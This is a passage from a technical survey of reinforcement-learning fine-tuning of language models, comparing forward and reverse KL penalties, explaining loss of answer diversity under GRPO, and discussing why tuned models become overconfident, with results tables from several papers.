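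Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether the divergence affects diversity by changing the course of training or by changing the best model that training can reach. They suggest raising α gradually during training. If the final model's answers were still diverse, the course of training would probably be the main cause.

Training is also unstable at low values of α, such as α ≤ 0.5, without the cap. But the cap weakens the correction that distinguishes forward KL, so the α = 0 model did not train on exact forward KL. The main evidence comes from one prover and one kind of task.

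### Rehearsing mastered problems

DPH-RL, the method in *The Choice of Divergence*, applies its penalty only to problems the model has mastered. Before training, the reference model answers each problem eight times. In the main experiments, a problem counts as mastered if at least six answers are correct for Llama, or at least seven for Qwen. The model trains on mastered problems using only a divergence from the reference model, estimated from stored correct answers, and on the rest using only the reward.

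The Llama model was trained on BIRD, a collection of database questions. For the single-attempt figures below, it always chose the most likely token. The fifth row shows DPH-RL's main Jensen–Shannon version, and the last row shows the results when every problem with a stored correct answer was in both groups.

| Training | BIRD, one attempt | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, one attempt | Spider, pass@16 |
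|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| GRPO with reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon, all problems | 57.4% | 76.6% | 71.8% | 90.3% |

Both main versions of DPH-RL beat GRPO on every measure, so the extra coverage did not reduce single-attempt accuracy here. Reverse KL matched forward KL on BIRD's pass@16 and fell behind only on the unfamiliar databases. The gap was wider when Li and colleagues tested the SQL-trained models on mathematics. Average pass@k was 60.4% for the reference model, 61.0% with forward KL, 52.4% with GRPO and 48.5% with reverse KL. The usual account of reverse KL doesn't readily explain why a penalty for moving away from the reference model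 would lower pass@k more than no penalty.

Another experiment in the same paper used a model built to write SQL solutions in five styles, with 32 answers sampled for each question. After training with reverse KL, most answers were in one style, while forward KL preserved much more of the mixture of styles.

Llama showed a similar pattern after training on mathematics itself. Its average pass@k fell from 55.1% to 51.8% with GRPO and 49.6% with reverse KL, but only to 54.4% with forward KL. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 70.4% with forward KL and 68.0% with reverse KL. That whole difference comes from two competitions with 30 problems each, where the forward-KL model solved five more problems in total. The small differences on the other five tests cancel out.

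### Is the gain due to the divergence or the old answers?

Minimising forward KL on stored correct answers amounts to filtered fine-tuning. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their forward-KL version as a form of experience replay, an older technique that mixes past examples into training to prevent forgetting. In this version, minimising the divergence is therefore the same calculation as rehearsing the stored answers.

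The reverse-KL baseline differs from the forward-KL method in direction, but it also applies a weaker penalty, samples from the model during training and uses no stored answers. A closer control would apply reverse KL to the same mastered problems at a comparable strength.

The closest thing to such a control is a set of runs that used the same stored answers with different divergences between reverse and forward KL. Moving α towards forward KL, from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.2, raised pass@16 on Spider from 80.1% to 82.5% to 83.6% (these α values follow α-DPG's numbering, which runs opposite to the paper's own). On BIRD, pass@16 rose from 69.1% to 70.4%. Single-attempt accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that the divergence has some effect of its own, although the same penalty weight may have a stronger effect under one divergence than another.

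The choice of old answers has at least as large an effect. With Jensen–Shannon throughout, pass@16 on Spider was 84.1% in the main version and 90.3% when rehearsal covered all problems. With all problems covered, pass@16 on BIRD also exceeded the reference model's, but single-attempt accuracy fell below GRPO's. A better compromise came from a stricter rule, which rehearsed only problems with eight correct answers out of eight and kept all eight. It selected 692 of 8,958 problems, and pass@16 was 73.5% on BIRD and 87.2% on Spider, with single-attempt accuracy of 61.4% on BIRD.

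### Reversing only the direction

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Listwise Policy Optimization*, ran a more tightly controlled comparison. For each problem, the model samples a group of answers, and the method builds a target distribution over that group alone. Answers with higher rewards get a larger share of the probability, and a temperature τ controls how much larger. Because the group is finite, the method can calculate the target exactly and minimise either forward or reverse KL to it, using the same data, rewards and temperature.

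The experiments covered five combinations of model and task, spanning number puzzles, mathematics, programming and geometry, each with three ways of setting the temperature. Forward KL had higher pass@k than reverse KL in 13 of the 15 settings. Both versions beat the corresponding standard algorithm on pass@1 in 13 settings. On pass@k, forward KL beat it in all 15 and reverse KL in 11. In number puzzles with different group sizes, reverse KL was better at pass@1 and forward KL at pass@64. The tradeoff between coverage and pass@1 therefore appeared in that test too, though it wasn't a general rule across the tasks.

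This is good evidence that the direction of the KL matters, but the reason may not be the familiar one. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the formulas for the two gradients imply that, on any one problem, they point the same way at the start of each update but differ in size. At τ = 1, the forward KL gradient is about 1.7 times as large as the reverse KL gradient if almost every answer in the group is wrong, and about 0.6 times as large if almost every answer is right. Forward KL therefore puts more weight on hard problems, which could raise pass@k by itself. The gradients differ in other ways only after the model has begun to change.

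The target also covers only answers that the current model has just produced, and the main experiments had no penalty for moving away from the reference model. In this method, forward KL can slow the loss of a rare answer, but it can't restore one that no longer appears in any group of sampled answers.

### Combining both directions

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that combining both kinds of objective works best. Their method, DMPO, keeps GRPO's reward objective, which they describe as mode-seeking, and adds a term that matches the model's distribution to a reward-based target over each group of answers. They present this term as an approximation to forward KL, but they use the squared distance between the two distributions, the divergence behind the Brier score, because forward KL's gradient can become very large when the model gives an answer almost no probability.

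DMPO was tested on ten kinds of optimisation problem, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. Answers were measured by the share that were valid and by a quality score relative to a conventional solver, since a valid answer can still be poor. On problems presented as images, DMPO produced valid answers 61.9% of the time and had a quality score of 43.1%, compared with 55.7% and 38.4% for GRPO. On six mathematics tests, DMPO's average accuracy was 44.5%, compared with 42.5% for GRPO.

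These gains are in answer quality, and the main comparisons do not include pass@k. DMPO's outputs had lower entropy than GRPO's, which the paper interprets as a more structured kind of diversity. Training with the matching term alone gave a quality score of 38.5%, about the same as GRPO, which supports combining the two. However, the table with that result seems to mix figures from two benchmarks.

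The matching term also requires less variety than it appears to. DMPO compares answers by their average log-probability per token, to avoid favouring short ones. Suppose two answers of 400 tokens have rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, and the method's temperature is 1. The better answer's share of the target distribution is then 1.35 times the other's. To match that ratio using per-token averages, the model would have to make the full text of the better answer about 10⁵² times as probable as the full text of the other.

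FlowRL, a related method by Zhu and colleagues, learns an estimate of the constant that makes the reward-based target sum to 1 over all answers. *Beyond Mode Collapse* points out that FlowRL still minimises reverse KL to that target. In the paper's tests, FlowRL scored 38.9% for quality on the image problems, slightly above GRPO, but averaged 40.2% in mathematics, below GRPO.

A narrower way to combine the two is to protect particular tokens. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, found that GRPO suppresses unlikely uses of words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Their method removes the least likely tokens from a copy of the model's next-token distribution. It then adds a forward-KL penalty towards that copy when a rare token that survived the filter appears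 in an answer with a below-average reward.

This gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model an average accuracy of 60.2% on five mathematics tests, 2.7 points above the best earlier method. Rewarding entropy in general made training collapse even sooner than under plain GRPO, because it also raised the probability of irrelevant words.

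## Is the loss of diversity set by the target rather than the divergence?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the target distribution itself concentrates on very few answers, so even a model that matched it exactly would have little variety. They therefore think that replacing the divergence addresses the wrong part of the problem. The conference version of their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), states that the objective "by construction induces diversity collapse, regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used".

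The argument is convincing when rewards are graded, as in preference tuning. But when all correct answers earn the same reward, the target can't explain why a tuned model loses correct answers that its reference model could produce, so the training process is the more likely cause.

### Simple and flexible models

Like Wu and colleagues, discussed in the section on distillation, GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the contrast between "mode-seeking" reverse KL and "mass-covering" forward KL applies to models too simple to fit their target. They think a large language model is flexible enough to come close to the whole target under either divergence, so they focus on the optimum of the training objective. Both arguments have the same weakness, which is that a language model can't adjust its probabilities for each prompt separately.

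### The odds between two answers

With a reverse-KL penalty, the target is p(y) = q₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Dividing the probability of answer a by that of answer b cancels Z, and taking logarithms gives

log(p(a)/p(b)) = log(q₀(a)/q₀(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β.

If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the first term is zero and the odds are exp((r(a) − r(b))/β). At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as likely. If a reward model scores two good stories 0.9 and 0.8, this target gives the second almost no probability.

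If the rewards are equal, the second term is zero and the target keeps the reference model's odds at every β. Lowering the penalty therefore doesn't make a rare correct answer any more likely relative to a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation, where one of two equally rewarded answers was 15 times as likely as the other both before and after training.

When the answer with the higher reward is less likely under the reference model, which answer is more likely in the target depends on β. In one of their examples, two answers have rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the reference model makes the first about 6.7 times as likely as the second. The two are equally likely in the target at β = 0.13. The second is 1.8 times as likely as the first at β = 0.1, and about ten billion times as likely at β = 0.01.

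### A forward-KL penalty gives a different target

Now suppose the penalty is β KL(q₀‖q). Adding a little probability to answer y changes the objective at a rate of r(y) + βq₀(y)/q(y). At the optimum, this rate must be the same for every answer, since otherwise moving probability between answers would raise the objective. Calling the common rate Λ and solving for q gives the optimum stated earlier,

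q(y) = βq₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

with Λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Answers with equal rewards again keep their reference odds, but unequal rewards have a milder effect. If there are only two answers, with equal reference probabilities and rewards of 1 and 0.9, then at β = 0.001 the better one is 200 times as likely. That is still very concentrated, and GX-Chen and colleagues count it as collapse. But the other answer would turn up at least once in 256 samples about 72% of the time, whereas under the reverse-KL penalty it would practically never appear.

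The same method shows why this penalty does not turn training into a forward-KL fit. For a forward KL to a fixed target h, the corresponding rate is h(y)/q(y). Making the two rates agree, up to a constant c, requires

h(y) = βq₀(y) + (r(y) + c)q(y),

which changes whenever the model changes, unless all rewards are equal. The usual intuition that forward KL covers the whole target therefore need not apply.

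### What the target can't explain

With rewards of 0 and 1, the target multiplies the reference model's probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, which is greater than 1 if the reference model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A model that matched the target would therefore have a higher pass@k on such questions at every k. In the previous section's experiments, however, GRPO lowered pass@256 on Lean proofs and pass@16 on database questions. The target doesn't explain these drops, although training on some problems may have changed the model's behaviour on others.

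Part of the disagreement is about what counts as diverse. GX-Chen and colleagues want all good answers to have similarly high probabilities. If the reference model gives one correct answer a thousand times the probability of another, they would say that a target with the same ratio has collapsed, even though the imbalance existed before reinforcement learning began.

Entropy can also fall without any loss of variety among correct answers. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split a model's entropy into three parts:

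- the uncertainty about whether the answer is right;
- the entropy among correct answers, multiplied by the accuracy;
- the entropy among wrong answers, multiplied by the error rate.

In the earlier three-answer example, removing the wrong answer lowers the entropy from 0.90 to 0.56 nats, while the two correct answers keep their odds of three to one. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the entropy among wrong answers was usually several times that among correct ones. Higher accuracy alone would therefore lower the total entropy.

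### MARA and the choice between 1 and 2

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards to make the target more even. It first picks an anchor z, the good answer in the batch to which the reference model gives the most probability. Every answer y above a reward threshold then receives

r(z) + β[log q₀(z) − log q₀(y)].

The bonus for a rare answer exactly offsets its lower probability under the reference model, so all good answers have the same probability in the new target. In the three-answer example at β = 0.5, the third answer's reward rises from 1 to 1.55, and the target changes from (0.17, 0.62, 0.21) to (0.12, 0.44, 0.44). At β = 0.001, an answer a thousand times rarer than the anchor gets a bonus of only 0.007.

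They tested MARA by asking Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Under ordinary training with various penalty strengths, all but one run ended up giving a single answer. In most of them it was 1, which the base model already gave more often. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

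The ordinary runs collapsed further than the formula predicts. Both answers earn the same reward, so the target keeps the base model's odds between them at every penalty strength and in every run. It can't explain why one run kept both answers, or why some of the others settled on the answer that was less likely under the base model.

GX-Chen and colleagues do not report the base model's odds, so the size of the discrepancy is unknown. The odds could be very uneven. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls when the prompt called for a uniform choice. In some cases the gap between logits was over 14 nats, which corresponds to odds of more than a million to one. If the base model's odds were that uneven, the target would predict runs that produce only 1s,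 but runs that ended on 2 would be even harder to explain.

In a second test, GX-Chen and colleagues used a reward model instead of an automatic check. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on user prompts, then sampled ten answers to each of a set of creative questions. They added MARA to RLOO, a standard algorithm, so the RLOO row is the fairest comparison. They scored the test answers with a different reward model from the one used in training.

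| Training | Test reward | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved quality and, with the forward-KL penalty, clearly increased the number of distinct answers. With reverse KL, the increase was about the size of the standard error. Ordinary training had hardly reduced this number, so the test provides little evidence about whether MARA prevents a severe collapse. Variety of meaning fell in every trained model.

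One limitation is that MARA evens out the probabilities of whole texts, so an idea that can be worded in many ways gets more total probability than one that can't. In a test on designing drug molecules, MARA found slightly more unique high-reward molecules than the usual method (6,834 against 6,569 at one setting), but they were no more varied in structure.

### Collapse without a restricted model

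In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) used GRPO with β = 0 to train a model that could represent any target exactly. The model was a table of 20 possible answers, three of which were correct. As explained earlier, any mix of correct answers is optimal when β = 0.

The model still collapsed. When the three correct answers started out equally likely, one came to dominate in each of five runs, but not always the same one. When the starting odds were 4:2:1, the initially most likely answer dominated every time. Entropy among the correct answers fell to about 16% of its maximum, whereas keeping the starting odds would have left it at 87%. With more even odds of 1.5:1.2:1, it fell to about 32%, from a starting value of 99%.

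The cause is how GRPO uses samples. Each time a correct answer appears in a group, the update raises its logit. If one correct answer is three times as likely as another, it appears three times as often, so its logit rises faster and the odds in its favor grow. If the answers start out equally likely, one gets ahead by chance. Once an answer's probability has fallen to 1%, it appears in only about 8% of groups of eight samples, and its probability falls further as the logits of the other answers rise.

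*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes two related biases. Common correct answers are more likely to gain probability, and those gains are proportional to the answers' starting probabilities. Only the first bias changes the odds between correct answers. If one correct answer rises from 0.3 to 0.75 and another from 0.1 to 0.25, both are multiplied by 2.5, so the odds between them are still three to one.

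Huang and colleagues show that sampling noise can reduce variety even when it favours no answer on average. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and training on its own samples moves the first answer's probability to 0.6 or 0.4 with equal chance. That probability still averages 0.5, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats either way. These losses add up over repeated updates. The proof assumes that entropy is a concave function of the weights along each update, which may not hold in a real network. But in their experiments, the standard ways of reducing noise in GRPO-style training also slowed the fall in entropy.

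The direction of the KL can't explain a collapse at β = 0. Huang and colleagues prove that the forward KL from a model's distribution over its correct answers to its full distribution equals −log of its accuracy, or 0.92 nats at an accuracy of 0.4. Raising accuracy therefore lowers a forward KL, even though many researchers describe the same training as a limiting case of reverse KL. The target here changes with the model, so it doesn't hold the original odds in place.

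A KL penalty pulls the model back towards those odds, which may be why GX-Chen and colleagues' simulation kept its ratio of 15. But it also resists the shift from wrong answers to correct ones. Huang and colleagues use a reverse KL that penalises only changes in the odds among correct answers. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics for up to 20 epochs, a version of this penalty preserved the odds about as well as an ordinary KL penalty and gave consistently higher accuracy. Reverse KL can therefore protect diversity when it is applied to the distribution over correct answers.

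Other remedies give rare correct answers more weight. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, and divides each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. Lochab and colleagues add a forward KL that pulls the correct answers towards equal probability. This raised pass@64 by up to 10 percentage points on AIME 2024, or about three of its 30 competition problems. Their method changes both the target and the divergence, so the gain doesn't show which change matters more.

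### Clipping and the starting model

PPO and GRPO stop pushing a token's probability up or down once it has changed by a set proportion, a technique called clipping. With a 20% limit on increases, a token at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, and one at 60% reaches it at 72%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the limit on increases lowers entropy and the limit on decreases raises it. The result, averaged over three runs, held for both true and random rewards. Random rewards don't favour any answer, so clipping can change a model's diversity independently of the target.

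The starting model matters partly because training can only reinforce answers that it samples. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quote, rewarding only the exact words. Qwen2-7B, which started out producing the quote about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. Yet by the same arithmetic as for the Lean prover, a model that matched the target exactly would almost always produce the quote, even at β = 0.1. Clay and colleagues also found that rewarding partial matches could teach models behaviour that was almost absent at first, which suggests that the obstacle was finding the answer.

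### When raters prefer familiar text

In preference tuning, the reward itself can favour common answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that raters tend to prefer text to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the answers are equally correct. A reward model that predicted the raters' judgments perfectly would reproduce this bias.

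If the reward includes a bonus of λ log q₀(y) for familiar text, the target raises the reference odds between two otherwise equal answers to the power 1 + λ/β. When λ and β are both 0.1, odds of three to one become nine to one. Better optimisation would bring the model closer to this narrower target, which fits GX-Chen and colleagues' explanation well. Fine-tuning on demonstrations has no built-in push towards less variety. The same paper finds that it can leave a model with too little or too much variety, depending on the model and the data.

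### An experiment to separate the explanations

Kruszewski and colleagues agree with GX-Chen and colleagues about what the target is, but they think the reference model's odds among correct answers are worth keeping. They blame reverse KL for the loss of diversity, and only in models that can't match the target exactly. GX-Chen and colleagues assume that the model can come close to the target, and they want to replace the reference model's odds with more even ones.

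*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the loss of diversity to reverse KL when the model can't represent its target. It adds that reverse KL can't be used with the fully filtered target, because the divergence would be infinite for any real model.

Whether a model should keep its reference odds depends on what people want from it, but researchers can test whether training reaches the target. They could take several thousand prompts with two or three acceptable answers each and measure the reference model's odds on each prompt. They could then train copies of the model towards the same target with forward and reverse KL, using both small and large groups of samples, and compare the final odds with the target's.

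| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Both divergences reach the target's odds | The target determines variety |
| Only reverse KL gives more uneven odds than the target, even with large groups | The divergence reduces variety |
| Both give uneven odds with small groups but reach the target with large ones | Sampling noise reduces variety |

The test needs many prompts because a model can easily match any odds on a single prompt. A limit on what the model can represent would show up only when the same weights must produce different odds for different prompts.

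## Why are base models often calibrated and tuned models overconfident?

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) plots GPT-4's calibration before and after tuning that included reinforcement learning from human feedback. Both plots cover part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, and use the model's probability for each answer letter as its confidence. Confidence closely matched the share of answers that were right before tuning, but the match was much worse afterwards. The report also describes large gains from the same tuning on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A model can therefore get better at picking true answers while its confidence becomes less reliable.

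Later models show a similar pattern. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared base and tuned models from four families on MMLU. The tuned models were consistently overconfident, meaning their confidence exceeded their accuracy. The expected calibration error was 23.68% for Gemma-3-12B-Instruct on MMLU and 21.23% for GPT-4o on medical questions.

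Developers of newer models seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found none in nine recent technical reports and model cards, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the detailed evidence comes from smaller open models.

### Why cross-entropy should calibrate meanings

The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token, and cross-entropy trains token probabilities directly. Open questions are harder, because "Europa" and "It's Europa" are different strings with the same meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) samples 50 answers to each question, groups them by meaning, and uses the share of answers with the most common meaning as the model's confidence.

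Cross-entropy is computed on strings, not meanings, but a model with miscalibrated confidence in meanings could still easily lower its loss. Suppose that on some questions a model gives the strings with its most probable meaning a total probability of 70%, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. If the model scaled those strings down to a total of 60% and scaled all others up to 40%, its loss would fall by an average of 0.023 nats per question.

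In the slope formula from the section on cross-entropy, let f be 1 for strings with the most common meaning and 0 for all others. Averaged over the questions at one confidence level, the slope is then confidence minus accuracy, so it is zero only when the two are equal. Kalai and colleagues' δ is a similar gap, measured at a single threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. A version of the result holds for every proper loss, so the logarithm isn't essential here either.

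The proof doesn't show that training reaches such a point. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn, but they have only partial theoretical support for this. Training on cross-entropy doesn't guarantee calibration by itself, because some image classifiers trained on it are severely overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that developers of classifiers care about accuracy and often keep training after the loss on new data has started to rise, whereas developers of language models stop earlier.

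### The model must predict its own answer

A language model can make this adjustment only through its next-token probabilities. If a is the factor applied to every answer with the commonest meaning, each token's probability must change by a factor proportional to

1 + (a − 1)g,

where g is the chance that the answer will have that meaning once the model has written the token. To lower a confidence of 70% to 60%, a must be 0.64. A first word that guarantees the commonest meaning then loses a seventh of its probability, and a first word that rules it out gains a third. A neutral opening such as "It is", which leaves the chance at 70%, keeps its probability.

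The model therefore needs an estimate of g from the first word onwards. It has to predict how often it will end up giving each answer, but it doesn't have to identify the right one. That is plausible for a question about a capital city, but much less so for a hard mathematics problem that the model solves step by step, because the final answer depends on steps it hasn't generated yet.

This leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Step-by-step reasoning can break their calibration. Reinforcement learning and DPO can also break it because they don't minimise a proper loss on the answers, although the theory doesn't imply that they always will.

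### What the tests found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Small models were calibrated about as well as large ones, even though they were right less often.

On a set of mostly competition-level mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model had a calibration error of 0.017 when it gave only the answer, 0.031 when it wrote a sentence, and 0.203 when it reasoned step by step. The tuned version's error was higher with sentences (0.507) but lower with reasoning (0.126), so tuning does not worsen calibration in every setting. Results were similar for the 4- and 14-billion-parameter models.

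Base models that reason step by step tend to be underconfident. If 60% of a model's solutions to every problem reach the right answer and its wrong answers are scattered, the most common answer is always right, but the model's confidence in it is only 60%. The model could lower its loss by favouring that answer from the start, but it can't compute the answer until it has worked through the problem.

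To test the condition more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues added a small set of weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained only those weights to predict the model's own answers from the question alone. Models that learned this easily were also well calibrated. Prediction was hardest and calibration worst for step-by-step reasoning and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. The comparison has only 15 points, all from one set of school mathematics problems.

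In another test, Mistral-7B remained fairly well calibrated after fine-tuning on demonstrations, which uses cross-entropy, but then became clearly miscalibrated after DPO. DPO also uses a proper score, as an earlier section explained, but it scores forecasts of which response people will prefer, so it does not tie the probability of an answer to how often the answer is true.

### Sharpening a 70/30 belief

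Tuning can make a model overconfident without changing its answers. Suppose a set of yes-or-no questions look alike to a model, which gives one answer a probability of 70% on each question and is right 70% of the time. If tuning sharpens the probabilities to 99% and 1%, the model still favors the same answers and is still right 70% of the time, but its confidence is now 99%.

| | 70/30 | 99/1 |
|---|---|---|
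| Top answer is right | 70% | 70% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.29 |
| Average logarithmic penalty | 0.61 | 1.39 |
| Average Brier penalty | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| A sampled answer is right | 58% | 69.6% |

The sharpened model does worse under both proper scores than a forecaster who always says 50/50, whose penalties are 0.69 and 0.5. But its average reward under an automatic check, shown in the last row, has improved. This reward is the improper linear score from the first section, so training on it alone would push the top answer's probability to 100%.

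A reverse-KL penalty limits the push toward the top answer but can still leave the model overconfident. Over the whole set, the average reward is 0.7 for the top answer and 0.3 for the other. With the 70/30 model as the reference and β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the top answer by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55, which raises its probability from 70% to 99.2%.

The model's confidence here depends on the direction of the KL. For each question, the target puts almost all its probability on the correct answer. A model that could tell the questions apart would match these targets, and its confidence would be justified. This model can't, so it has to fit one distribution to all of them. Minimising reverse KL averages the targets' log-probabilities, which gives the 99.2%. Forward KL instead averages their probabilities, which gives 70% and perfect calibration.

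Filtered fine-tuning gets this benefit only if developers keep the same number of correct answers for each question. Otherwise, the weighting towards easy questions described earlier raises the favourite answer's probability to 84% after one round and 93% after a second round sampled from the new model.

### Collapse onto one option, and how to repair it

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) trace overconfidence after preference tuning to what they call preference collapse. If 80% of people prefer one response to another, tuning can make the model favour that response by far more than four to one. They argue that the same effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

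They tested one model tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback (Vicuna) and three tuned with DPO. One fix was temperature scaling, which sets a single temperature using questions with known answers. Their own fix, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions using ordinary cross-entropy on the correct letter. The table shows the results on other questions from the same three datasets.

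| Model | Error after preference tuning | Error with temperature scaling | Error after repair | Accuracy before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% | 62.3%, 64.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 43.4%, 44.8% |
| Olmo2-7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 62.1%, 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 63.3%, 65.1% |

Returning to a proper loss on answers restored most of the calibration, as the theory suggests. Judges' preferences between the repaired and original models' responses were mixed, but scores on other tests of response quality changed little. The repair also reduced calibration error for all four models on a dataset it hadn't used, though temperature scaling did slightly better on two.

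The loss may not account for all of the improvement. Cross-entropy with label smoothing left Llama's error at 19.0%, although one would expect smoothing to lower confidence at least as much as plain cross-entropy does.

More intensive fine-tuning, which also trained the models to predict the text of the questions, raised accuracy to 83–85% for the three models that gained most, but it left calibration errors of 9–10%, even with an added penalty for miscalibration. Xiao and colleagues interpret this to mean that a model cannot be perfectly calibrated above a certain accuracy. That limit must come from what a given model can learn, because calibration alone is possible at any accuracy, as the first section showed. Most of the extra accuracy did not carry over to the new dataset, where Llama's accuracy was 79.9%, about the same as after the simpler repair.

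Luo and colleagues' recalibration method doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It chooses a temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities close to the base model's, measured by forward KL, using only questions on which the two models pick the same option. When they disagree, the base model's confidence applies to a different answer. If the base model gives the tuned model's choice a probability below 25% on a four-option question, the best temperature for that question is infinite, which would make every option equally likely.

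This method reduced Gemma's error from 23.68% to 8.60%, compared with 9.75% for temperature scaling with labelled questions. It also worked across models. Using the Gemma base model's confidence reduced GPT-4o's error on medical questions from 21.23% to 6.99%. A single temperature can't add knowledge or change the top answer, so much of the overconfidence in these tests was simple sharpening, as in the 70/30 example.

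### Confidence during training with verifiable rewards

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, and its average confidence on a competition test rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The next table gives averages over five mathematics tests, both for confidence computed from token probabilities and for the number the model writes when asked how sure it is. The overconfidence error counts only confidence levels at which confidence exceeds accuracy. Discrimination is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so assigning confidence at random would score 0.5.

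| Measure | Token probabilities, before | Token probabilities, after | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Overconfidence error | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| Discrimination | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) treats it as known that rewards for correctness worsen calibration, but the ordinary calibration error fell here. This error can fall even when wrong answers come with more confidence. If accuracy rises from 50% to 65% while confidence rises from 85% to 95%, the gap between them shrinks from 35 to 30 points. The clearest damage was to discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It fell for both kinds of confidence, and the model's stated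 confidence was almost useless for this purpose after training.

Stated confidence is a poor signal even before training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that models start out stating only a few high confidence values, and that they continue to do so even when training rewards calibration.

The 70/30 example suggests that tuned models become overconfident because the reward favours certainty even when the model can't tell which answer is right, and has no extra penalty for being certain and wrong. This seems a fuller explanation than that of Ma and colleagues, who argue that maximising reward alone causes overconfidence by leading a model to a single solution. Any mix of correct solutions is equally good under that objective, and certainty about a correct solution isn't overconfidence.

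Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, link the loss of calibration to falling entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and compared the average token probabilities of correct and incorrect solutions. Both rose during training, and the gap between them narrowed. Penalising entropy made this worse, while rewarding it helped, and the larger of two rewards helped more. In another run they held entropy near its starting level, and accuracy on a competition test ended higher than in ordinary training. They don't report that run's calibration, but its accuracy suggests that a model can improve without becoming so certain.

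### Why was the error already high before this training?

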